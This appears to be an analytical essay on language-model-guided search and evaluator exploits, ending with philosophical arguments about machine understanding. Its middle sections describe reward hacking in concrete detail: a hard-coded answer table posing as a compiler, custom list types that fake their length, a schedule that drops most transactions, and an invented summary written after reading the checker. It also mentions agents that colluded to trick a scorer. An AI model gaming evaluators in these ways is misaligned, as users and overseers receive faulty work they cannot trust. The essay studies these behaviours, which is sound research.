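All three explanations have some support. Heelan's trial shows a difference between models given the same prompt and number of runs, and HoF-Bench shows a difference between models using the same harness. Galea Curmi and Wilde's results, together with clearbluejar's extra stage, suggest that the harness can matter a great deal, especially for weaker models. More attempts find more flaws in almost every test, though with diminishing returns and more reports to check. None of these studies shows how much each factor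 contributed to Anthropic's results.

The participants also tend to credit what they supply. Anthropic attributes the results to improvements in its model, while Fort and Provos emphasise systems of the kind they build. Semgrep, which sells rule-based scanners, recommends using fixed rules to select suspicious code before a model reads it. Any of them could be right, but their interests are a reason to want a test that none of them designed.

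Such a test would combine every model with every harness, from a single plain prompt to a system that runs code and checks its own findings. Each combination would get the same budget on the same code, with enough runs to tell real differences from luck. The budget would have to include the time people spend checking reports, because otherwise a model that flags everything would look more efficient than it is. If the model matters most, the best model should stay ahead in every harness. If the harness matters most, the models should do about equally well in a good one. If the number of attempts matters most, cheap models should catch up with the best one as the budget grows.

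Existing studies have done parts of this experiment. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) combines several models with three agent frameworks, but only to filter false alarms from conventional scanning tools. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests several combinations of model and harness to separate their contributions, and finds that these systems have more difficulty discovering flaws than repairing them. *SWE-Test* (2026) also varies the harness and limits each attempt to 24 hours, but the cost of running a model for a day can differ greatly between models.

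Galea Curmi and Wilde come closest, because they used flaws that were not yet public and tracked both costs and false reports. They tested 24 combinations, but OpenAI's models ran in OpenAI's harness, Anthropic's in Anthropic's and most of the open models in a third, so a difference between two models could be due to their harnesses. They also did not equalise spending, and a run with GPT-5.5 cost several hundred times as much as one with Gemma.

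Code that models haven't seen in training is also hard to find. Once researchers report the flaws in a test set and developers publish the fixes, later models may train on those reports and fixes, so each new generation of models needs a new test set.

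## When the search exploits its own evaluator

People ask language models to hunt for vulnerabilities, but a hybrid can also find flaws that nobody asked for, in the program that scores its candidates. In digital evolution, candidates come from random mutation, so it is fair to describe an exploit as search finding a flaw. The deflationary reading describes every exploit of this kind that way. In a hybrid, however, a language model writes the candidates, and it can come to write an exploit in at least three ways.

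### Three routes to an exploit

In the sorting example, a program that returns an empty list gets full marks. A model might write such a program by mistake while trying to sort properly. The archive would then keep it because of its score, and later prompts would present it as the example to improve on.

The model might instead reuse a loophole from its training data. These data contain a good deal of code that passes tests without solving the problem, for instance by returning stored answers for the test inputs. A model that has learned this pattern may repeat it when a task looks similar, without analyzing how the current evaluator works.

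Or the exploit might be reasoned, meaning that the model works out from the task description, the earlier scores or the evaluator's code that only the order counts, and returns an empty list for that reason.

A search can reach the same exploit by accident or by reasoning, so the finished program does not show which route produced it. The routes can also combine, because selection amplifies a reasoned exploit as readily as an accidental one.

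One way to tell them apart is to measure how often the exploit appears in independent samples. If the model writes it with probability q each time, the formula for repeated draws gives the chance that it appears at least once in a run without feedback. A tiny q and an archive full of exploits suggest that the search amplified an accident. A high q means that the model already tends to write the exploit, either from training or by reasoning about the prompt. If the exploit is much more common in evolutionary runs than q predicts, feedback must have helped to produce it.

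The model's written reasoning, when researchers have it, is more direct evidence. A model that writes "the tests never check for missing numbers" and then returns an empty list has probably exploited the evaluator on purpose. The absence of such a remark is weaker evidence that the exploit was unintentional, since companies often publish only summaries of their models' reasoning, and a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

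Checking whether an exploit recurs on new tasks also helps tell these kinds of exploit apart. A particular bug should rarely be useful against a different evaluator. Familiar loopholes should recur on tasks that resemble those in training, while reasoned exploits should change to fit each evaluator, including unusual ones. Finally, researchers can tell the model not to exploit the evaluator, which may discourage deliberate exploits but does little to help it avoid evaluator bugs.

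### Three transactions out of 300

In their token-based comparison of evolution and sampling, Oved and colleagues also reran the winning programs. One task was to order 300 database transactions so that they would run as fast as possible. AdaEvolve's best program placed only three of the 300, and the evaluator accepted the schedule. The program's score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling, by far the largest advantage in the study. When the researchers counted only programs that placed every transaction, AdaEvolve's advantage fell to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all forty of its winning programs placed them all.

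In 3 of the 120 runs, the highest-scoring program used the exploit. In the worst of these runs, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and over a third of all candidates had its score. Each run had 200 proposals, so a model that introduced the exploit once in 8,000 proposals would do so in about 2.5% of runs, which is 3 in 120. Selection can account for all the copies, so the archive from the worst run, viewed alone, may greatly overstate the model's tendency to cheat.

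Independent sampling apparently never produced the exploit, since its best score from 8,000 attempts was only about a fifth as high. But if the exploit appeared at a rate of one in 8,000, that many attempts would all miss it 37% of the time, so the figures give no reason to think that feedback led the model to it. They also do not show why the model first wrote such a program. It may have been a scheduling bug or a deliberate omission, and the audit could not distinguish the two because it examined programs rather than the model's reasoning.

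In a repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5 mini, all 118 winners that the researchers checked placed every transaction. This is only weak evidence of a difference between the models, because if they were equally likely to produce the exploit, all three cases would come from GPT-5 mini about one time in eight.

The evaluator made a clearer difference. On PRISM, the task of scheduling requests to a language model, the best program in 22 of 120 runs answered only 2% of requests, although a filter removed these before the comparison. On Cloudcast, the evaluator calculated the cost of a data transfer from prices stated in the candidate's own plan, and two of 113 winning programs understated those prices. Rerunning those programs gave the same false price, so the researchers had to compare the plans with the real network. The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem check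 the output directly, and the audit found no exploits there.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes an even simpler accident. The programs had to decide what a language model should discard from its working memory to stay within a limit. One mutation produced a program that did nothing, and it succeeded because the evaluator never checked how many entries the program had kept. Writing such a program requires no insight into the evaluator. In another run, the researchers rejected an exploit from round 1,264 and instead reported a program from round 1,073 that the search had not kept.

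*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. Its system, Vesper, has a second agent read each candidate and bar suspected exploits from becoming parents.

### Exploits that take programming knowledge

Other exploits are harder to explain as a mistake. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and describes exploits as a frequent problem. One mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Python lets a program define its own kind of list and choose what number the length function returns for it, so an evaluator that uses this function to count items will accept whatever number the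 candidate supplies. Another user said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating."

Random mutation would almost never produce such a list, because several lines of code have to fit together. The model's learned prior made the list likely enough to turn up. The trick uses only ordinary Python, so the model may have already known it or may have worked it out for this evaluator. The mathematicians' accounts don't show which, because they include neither how often the exploit appeared nor the model's reasoning.

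The same kinds of exploits seem to recur. AlphaEvolve's developers saw enough common patterns to describe them in a prompt for a second model, which looks for known weaknesses before an experiment starts. Users found this check valuable, but exploits still appeared during runs.

Alexander Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, described similar exploits to Dharna and colleagues. FunSearch's programs altered their inputs, guessed the names of functions in software libraries, and returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected ordinary ones. One program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier.

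A sophisticated exploit is weak evidence that the model reasoned its way to it, though we would assume careful planning if a person had done the same. Novikov describes the models of that time as very simple and attributes their success on cap sets to hill climbing, which means repeatedly keeping small improvements. FunSearch also asked its model only to complete a function, which left little room to write out a plan.

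Ordinary programming habits can be enough to exploit an evaluator. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI in computer systems research, describes a program that bypassed an undefined memory limit by catching the resulting error and carrying on. Programmers routinely write code that catches errors, usually for good reasons. In another task, a program had to balance the load among a language model's "experts", the subnetworks that share its work, and it did so by giving 97% of them zero weight. The researchers saw more exploits, and subtler ones, when models could rewrite whole files than when they could make only small edits.

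A language model can also mislead an evaluator out of habit, in a way that looks like deceit. Dharna and colleagues report on ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles that are meant to require particular skills. A second model labels the skills each puzzle needs, and an archive collects puzzles for every combination. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments listing skills the code did not need. The second model copied these skills into its labels, and the archive filled with simple scripts under impressive labels. The researchers stopped this by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

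Dharna and colleagues call this lying, but there is a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for a puzzle with certain skills, and comments usually describe what code is supposed to do. Comments that matched the request helped puzzles fill empty places in the archive. Selection would have favoured such comments even if the first model had done no reasoning about how the second one assigned labels.

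*Harmony Harness* (2026) shows that when an exploit recurs on new tasks, it can mean either that the same program still works or that the same strategy has reappeared in a new program. The paper reports a search for harnesses that help models write secure code. One variant scored 100% on the search's 30 tasks, compared with 46.7% for the original harness, but the code it produced was not secure. In runs of another search system, versions with hard-coded information about the tasks' crashes repeatedly appeared. Such a version is useless on new tasks because its stored information no longer applies, but the strategy of storing answers can still work wherever a system has access to the tests. To find out whether a model has learned to exploit evaluators, researchers therefore need to check whether the strategy carries over, even if the program does not.

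### Visible and hidden tests

Most of these accounts are anecdotes, so they do not show how exploits vary with the model and the search. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried to measure this on 30 programming tasks. The smallest was to write a parser for a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest was an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents received a full description and a set of visible tests, which they could run as often as they liked. Each visible test checked one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, so a database that had passed separate tests for joining tables and grouping rows might have to do both in one query. The researchers then calculated

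gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The experiments covered three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, the last with several models) and three search strategies. AIDE builds a tree of versions and expands the most promising one. Linear always revises the latest version. Autoresearch also revises one version at a time but keeps track of the best so far.

Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, but every model had a gap. The search strategy had a less consistent effect. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points with all three strategies. AIDE gave Codex its best hidden score but gave OpenCode its largest gap.

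The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the runs, and the worst cases often became worse as the search continued. In an earlier study of code for graphics processors, Zhao and colleagues compared the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure with the share that improved in realistic use. The difference grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after a hundred.

In one run, the model wrote a program that exploited the visible tests, and the search selected it. Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real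 compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the table version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

This is very unlikely to have been an accident, because Codex had to take several steps that made sense only as a way of passing the tests. It may well have learned the general idea of storing answers in training. AIDE could select the table without any information about compilers, but only after the model had built it.

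### Unfinished work or gaming

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking. A half-finished database would also pass simple tests and fail complicated ones, even if the model had made an honest attempt at the whole task. The gap may therefore measure unfinished work more than gaming.

The researchers' own inspection of the programs supports this objection. Deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, a program handled each feature with separate code, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows could not use columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this is not deliberate gaming.

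Adding visible tests that combined features did not consistently narrow the gap. It fell from 35 to 9 points for the database, but rose by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several others. If agents were mainly exploiting missing tests, we would expect more consistent improvement. Some of the combinations were probably just difficult.

A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision provides further evidence. Its developers used a different collection of tests, so the compiler could not have been tuned to SpecBench's visible ones. It still passed 97.8% of those and 83.3% of the hidden tests, a gap of 14.5 points. It handled most valid programs correctly but accepted many invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues regard this as reward hacking against the developers' tests, which contained only valid programs. It seems more natural to say that the work was incomplete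 and nobody had checked whether the compiler rejected invalid programs.

Given this objection, stronger models' smaller gaps on SpecBench may mean that they finish more of the work, which is little evidence of how readily they would use a loophole they had noticed. The gap can still do harm, because a user who relies on the visible tests gets a faulty program whether the model used a loophole or left the work unfinished. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming by outcomes and don't mention intent, so their definition can cover some of the unfinished programs too.

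### Exploits in single attempts

Exploits do not become rare when nobody selects among candidates, which suggests that selection does not produce most of them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested models in eight settings without keeping an archive or choosing the best of many answers. In one setting, a model had to summarise an article whose file was empty, and the check tested only whether it had submitted every answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary. Every leading model in the study gamed the evaluation at least some of the time in most settings, including several that did not involve programming.

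Amplification cannot explain these results. To look for another cause, the researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards successful answers and so makes the reasoning behind them more likely. Exploit rates rose by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% in the others. Much of this training uses programming problems, so the difference is consistent with models learning loopholes there and reusing them on similar tasks.

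Some results suggest that models exploit the evaluator by reasoning about the score. Every model tested at low and high effort exploited more at high effort, although the margins of error overlapped in three of six cases. Trained models also wrote more often that they could score well without completing the task. But the two Claude models exploited at least as often with no written reasoning as with any amount of it, so exploitation does not require written reasoning.

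The researchers acknowledge they cannot distinguish exploits learned in training from the effects of a general style of reasoning. The earlier models may also have relied on similar considerations without writing them down. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

An explicit instruction not to use the exploit lowered the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In a setting where models recorded sales, the rate fell almost to zero. An instruction would probably not reduce simple mistakes this much, so many of these exploits seem to have been avoidable choices.

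*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research into the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. It reports that the agents worked together for days to trick a scorer into accepting cheats.

### What remains of the deflationary reading

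How well the three claims of the deflationary argument hold up depends on the route.

| Route | Finds whatever scores well | Needs no grasp of the task | Exploit reveals only the evaluator and the amount of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified accident | Roughly true, given enough attempts | True | Mostly true |
| Familiar loophole | True mainly of holes like those in training | True, but it takes knowledge of code and tests | Partly false, since it also reveals something the model has learned |
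| Reasoned exploit | Limited by what the model can work out | True, but it takes some grasp of the evaluator | False |

The claim about the task is the strongest. Codex's table required no knowledge of how to translate C, and a model can invent a summary without an article to read. But the conclusion does not follow from that claim. Someone who passes an exam by finding out how it is marked may know nothing about the subject but has still devised a strategy. The same is true of a system that works out what its evaluator measures and builds something to satisfy it.

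An optimiser can miss high-scoring exploits, even accidental ones, because what it finds depends partly on how it searches. In Oved and colleagues' study, 117 of 120 runs missed a flaw in the evaluator that would have raised the score about fivefold.

Dharna and colleagues give another example from NetHack, a dungeon game. An agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, and it learned by reinforcement, with extra rewards based on a language model's judgement of what counts as progress. It succeeded in 40% of its attempts without going to the Oracle, by eating a monster that causes hallucinations and waiting until another monster took on the Oracle's appearance. Earlier learning methods had missed this exploit, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had led to deeper exploration. If so, the exploit is a sign of the method's strength, as Krakovna and colleagues'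 remark about very good algorithms would suggest.

A defender of the deflationary reading could argue that a reasoned exploit is still the result of search, because the model searched among ideas in its written reasoning, but by that argument human planning would be "only search" too.

The deflationary reading therefore explains some exploits well, probably including the schedule with three transactions, and others poorly. Nobody knows how common each kind is. Most reports describe the finished exploit but not how often it appeared in independent samples or the reasoning that led to it.

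### Understanding and capability

The deflationary argument combines the question of whether an exploit shows understanding with the question of whether it shows a capability that matters. Answering no to one does not answer the other.

An exploit can do harm even if nothing in the system understood it. Without the audit, Oved and colleagues might have reported a fivefold improvement, and someone might have installed a scheduler that left out 297 of every 300 transactions. The harm would have been the same whether the exploit began as a bug or a plan. In this case, the ability to find holes belongs to the whole system, including the loop and its budget, and can't be explained by the model alone.

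A model can also recognise a flaw in its evaluator without exploiting it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when models were told they could skip a task they were unable to solve, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still invented them 7% of the time. The instruction changed how often the models took advantage of the checking program, not how well they could read it. A low exploit rate can therefore hide an ability that would appear under different instructions.

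How the search found an exploit still helps predict what will happen after the evaluator is fixed. If the exploit was an accident, checking that every transaction is present will probably end the problem until another bug happens to score well. A model that reasons about its score may look for a different flaw, and a list of earlier exploits will be less help in anticipating it. To test this, researchers could fix each flaw, rerun the same model with the same budget, and record how quickly it finds another.

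## Arguments over whether such systems understand

A model that exploits its evaluator may understand how the scoring works but nothing about the task. Any claim that a system understands must therefore specify what it understands. When the system has made a discovery, the relevant question is usually whether it understands why the solution works.

### What philosophers ask for

A small puzzle illustrates the requirements. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 can we choose so that none of them divides another? We can choose the 50 numbers from 51 to 100, because doubling any of them gives more than 100. We can't choose more than 50. Every whole number is an odd number, called its odd part, multiplied by some number of twos (possibly none). For example, 24 is 3 × 2 × 2 × 2, so its odd part is 3. There are only 50 odd numbers up to 100, so any 51 choices include two with the same odd part,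 and the smaller divides the larger.

A search could find the set quickly, and an evaluator could confirm that it obeys the rule, so we would know that 50 is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) surveys what philosophers think understanding requires beyond such knowledge. Jonathan Kvanvig requires a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. Another view, according to Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, goes back at least to Aristotle and holds that we move from knowing that something is so to understanding why when we learn its cause. Numbers have no causes in the ordinary sense, but several philosophers, including Grimm, also count other kinds of dependence. Here the limit of 50 depends on how many odd numbers there are.

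Grimm also holds that someone who grasps such a structure can anticipate how a change in one part affects the others, in effect answering "what if" questions. Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld stress the ability to handle new cases, as when a mechanic makes sense of an unfamiliar engine. Suppose the puzzle allowed only odd numbers up to 99. Someone who had merely learned to take the upper half would offer the 25 odd numbers from 51 to 99. Someone who understood the argument would see that the smallest multiple to avoid is now three times a number instead of twice, and would take the 33 odd numbers from 35 to 99. The same proof, with threes in place of twos, shows that 33 is the limit.

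Strevens (2024) argues that a person can have a correct explanation without grasping it, and that grasping a property is roughly the ability to recognise instances of it. On his account, AFuzz gave evidence of some grasp when it spotted a known mistake in a very different compiler, whereas a fluent explanation of the original bug would not be such evidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether luck rules out understanding. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in a bad history book into a truth, and he thinks this reader could understand the history. Duncan Pritchard objects that the grasp has to come from a reliable source or method. A hybrid's lucky guess can meet even Pritchard's condition once a sound evaluator has checked it, but the check covers only the result, so any explanation must be checked separately. On either view, a long search for a discovery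 doesn't prevent anyone from understanding it afterwards.

### The model, the loop and the people

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument that running a program is never enough for understanding. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person inside follows the rules for matching shapes and hands back answers that a native speaker would accept. This person does what a computer does when it runs a program, but still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the program doesn't give the computer understanding either.

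The systems reply is that the person is only one part of the system. The whole, including the rule book and the notes, may understand Chinese even if the person does not, just as a brain can understand English although no single cell does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work mentally, and would then contain the whole system but still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply reject this argument because someone can carry out every step of a process without knowing what the whole process achieves.

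Searle's argument applies to every program, whether it searches blindly or solves the problem on the first attempt. It therefore gives no particular support to the deflationary reading, which depends on a contrast between search and insight.

The systems reply, which attributes understanding to the whole system, raises a practical question for hybrids because their parts are separate. The model's weights don't change during a run, so it keeps nothing of what it wrote. The archive keeps the programs but cannot answer questions about them. The loop can handle a changed problem by searching again, but someone with no understanding would have to do the same. If the model can explain the winning program when shown the code, it may have worked out the explanation only then, as any other reader might.

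We could also define the system to include the people who frame the problem and read the result. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, allow that a community can develop and sustain understanding collectively. But a system that includes mathematicians will almost always include someone who understands, which tells us little about whether the rest of the system does.

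### Block's machine of stored answers

The radio comparison comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with what the questioner has typed so far and types the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply.

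He makes a similar point about a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The quality of the games is no evidence that the man is good at chess.

A hybrid that finds something new is not this machine, since nobody can have stored the answer. Sheer size is another difference. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ sensible sentences of 20 words, and a conversation of a hundred sentences, which gives

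(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. This doesn't harm his argument, since he needs the machine only to be logically possible. But a language model with even a trillion internal numbers has to produce most of its replies from something far more compact than such a table.

A language model that proposes candidates for a search might be recombining other people's ideas, and the more a discovery owes to ideas in the training data, the less we can learn about the model from it. A system that learns without human examples can't be recombining ideas in this way. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) contrasts Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with AlphaGo Zero. Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions a second and judged them with rules based on grandmasters' knowledge. AlphaGo Zero received only the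 rules of Go, learned by playing against itself, and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

Block doesn't think avoiding stored answers is enough either. He describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and so types exactly what the philosopher would. In his opinion, the computer isn't doing philosophy. He thinks such devices lack a certain richness of processing, perhaps the use of abstract principles for learning and solving problems, but he admits he cannot say much more about it.

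Block also discusses a definition of intelligence, based on Newell and Simon's work, that requires a system to avert an explosion of search. People may fail this test if the system must avoid the explosion altogether, and some version of his lookup machine may pass if the system only has to delay it for long enough. So on Block's view, even a learned prior that greatly reduces search would not prove that the model is intelligent.

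Block's machine uses memory in place of intelligence, and a blind search uses repeated attempts. By Block's reasoning, the search's discoveries would not be intelligent either, however good they were. Language-model-guided search lies somewhere between these two systems and a human expert, and his argument doesn't establish where in that range intelligence begins.

### Competence without comprehension

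In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Daniel Dennett argued that competence without comprehension is normal in nature. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one, and a calculator adds correctly without knowing what a number is. In his view, comprehension is made of many such competences and comes in degrees.

Dennett sorted creatures by how they arrive at good behaviour. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour and survive or die by it. Skinnerian creatures try things and repeat what works. Popperian creatures test an action in their heads first, so that a bad idea can fail without killing them. Gregorian creatures also use thinking tools from others, such as words and arithmetic. Blind evolution of programs resembles the Darwinian kind. A model that drops an idea in its written reasoning, before any evaluator runs it, partly resembles the Popperian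 kind, and its whole prior comes from other people's thinking tools. But Dennett warned that people would overestimate how much their new tools comprehend. He was writing before today's language models, so we can't tell from the scheme or the warning how he would have classified a particular hybrid.

An opponent can accept that understanding comes in degrees and still object that an evaluator that only scores cannot supply reasons. If a program places 593 spheres, the evaluator returns 593. The number helps the software rank the program, but it doesn't explain why the arrangement works. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to give reasons. People who sort day-old chicks by sex are the standard contrast, since they may know which chicks are male without being able to say how they know. But it would be strange to say that someone understands the American Civil War if they can't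 explain anything about it. A loop guided by scores looks more like the chick sorter than like someone who understands the war.

Dennett answered that a reason can exist before anyone has thought of it. A cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest because it will then get more food, though the chick doesn't know this. Likewise, FunSearch's bin-packing rule worked because it avoided leaving small, useless gaps, and this was true before anyone read the code. That seems right, but the opponent can reply that the existence of a reason doesn't show that anyone has grasped it.

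The objection is sound for the evaluator alone but weaker for the combination of proposer and evaluator. The proposer can read its failed attempts and write down why they failed, and researchers can check whether those reasons are right. Some evaluators, such as Lean, check arguments rather than only returning scores.

### Evidence from inside the model

If the process matters, as Block argues, it is worth examining. Beckmann and Queloz do this in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), drawing on interpretability research, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a model do. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels of it.

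Understanding a concept involves connecting the different forms in which it appears. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. Its strongest responses are specific to that bridge. To test whether this was only a correlation, the researchers raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum. The model then described itself as the bridge, which shows that the pattern helps cause what the model writes.

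Understanding of the state of the world links such concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with one compact mechanism. For instance, a single rule for adding hours on a twelve-hour clock can replace a table of 144 entries. Beckmann and Queloz point to "grokking", in which a model that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples suddenly begins to handle new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens, as if it had replaced a long table with a rule.

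This is good evidence against the view that a language model is a lookup table. It is less informative about discoveries, because grokking happens in training and the usual hybrid does not train its model during the search. The model may bring principled understanding of arithmetic or geometry to the search, but any grasp of the new result has to come from applying what it has already learned to the text in its prompt. Beckmann and Queloz also find that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside shallow rules of thumb in the same model. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism performs a given task rather than whether language models as a class understand.

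### What mathematicians have written

Terence Tao credits current AI tools with "general cleverness" but not intelligence. He thinks the two tend to go together in people but are much less closely linked in AI tools, and he suggests treating the tools mainly as random generators of sometimes clever and often useful ideas. If he is right, a discovery that would be strong evidence of understanding in a person is weaker evidence of it in a model.

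In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. It states that if a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures local stretching, is the same non-zero constant everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The essay *Brute intelligence* quotes Tao as saying that the example was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force." This suggests that the result depended heavily on what the model had learned or worked out, and not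 only on the number of attempts, but it doesn't show whether the model grasped why the map works.

In his post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao worked through the example with some help from ChatGPT. He discussed it with ChatGPT while trying to generalise it, and ChatGPT also confirmed some of his calculations.

It is easy to accept a counterexample without understanding it, because checking one case is enough. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, emphasized the difference between counterexamples and proofs in discussing OpenAI's results, although he found the results extraordinarily impressive.

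A proof does not guarantee understanding either. Hadari and Koberda distinguish knowledge, the body of results and the evidence for them, from understanding, which they describe as a grasp of how ideas fit together that is clear enough to allow questions. They report that on 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean, and that two Lean organisations certified it the next day. Hadari and Koberda wrote only five days after the announcement, which is too soon for so large a claim to have been scrutinised enough. Even if the certificate is sound, mathematicians could not learn from it why the argument works, as with Asvin G.'s imagined proof of the same hypothesis.

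They do not claim that only people can understand, and they concede that a human author can also produce a paper by mechanical manipulation. Other mathematicians give priority to the human reader. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston's remark that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. In his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI* (unofficial transcript), Tao describes goals that mathematicians never had to state, such as a clear story and the training that authors get from solving the problem. He worries that AI tools may reach the stated goal but miss these.

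### Two programs that beat a record

Suppose a hybrid produces two record-breaking programs. Program A packs one more sphere into a kissing arrangement in dimension 11. It consists of several numerical routines with finely tuned constants, and nobody can see a pattern in the code or the coordinates. Program B addresses a puzzle like the one about divisors, before anyone knows the answer. It returns the upper half of the numbers for every size tested. A mathematician notices this and finds the proof by odd parts.

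| Position | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | No program understands | Only the mathematician understands |
| Systems reply | The whole might understand, but nothing yet suggests it | The whole understands if it includes the mathematician |
| Block | The record alone cannot decide | The record and the proof alone cannot decide |
| Dennett | Competence with little sign of comprehension | The same, and more comprehension if the system can use the pattern elsewhere |
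| Beckmann and Queloz | Depends on the mechanisms that produced it | Depends on the mechanisms that produced it |
| Hadari and Koberda | Adds to knowledge | Adds to knowledge and to the community's understanding |

The mathematician's proof is weaker evidence about the model than it may seem. The same model and loop could have written both programs, and B may be easy to explain only because its problem has a tidy answer. Our failure to explain A also doesn't prove that the model had no reason for its choices.

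Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. Before each candidate runs, researchers could ask the model to predict the candidate's score and give a reason. A model that wrote B by luck would predict no better than chance or a simple rule based on earlier scores. Researchers could then change the puzzle to odd numbers only and see whether the model moves the starting point to 35 without another search. The variants would have to be new to the model.

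With an open model, researchers could also look for an internal pattern that represents odd parts and suppress it. If the proposals got worse but unrelated programming did not, that would suggest the model had been using the idea. Results like these would matter to Block, to Dennett and to anyone who defines understanding by what it enables people to do.

Experiments would not persuade Searle, whose argument already allowed that a program might give all the right answers. They also cannot settle whether the mathematician is part of the system, because that depends on where we choose to draw its boundary. And because a single model can combine deep mechanisms with shallow ones, a good result on Program B would leave the question open for Program A.
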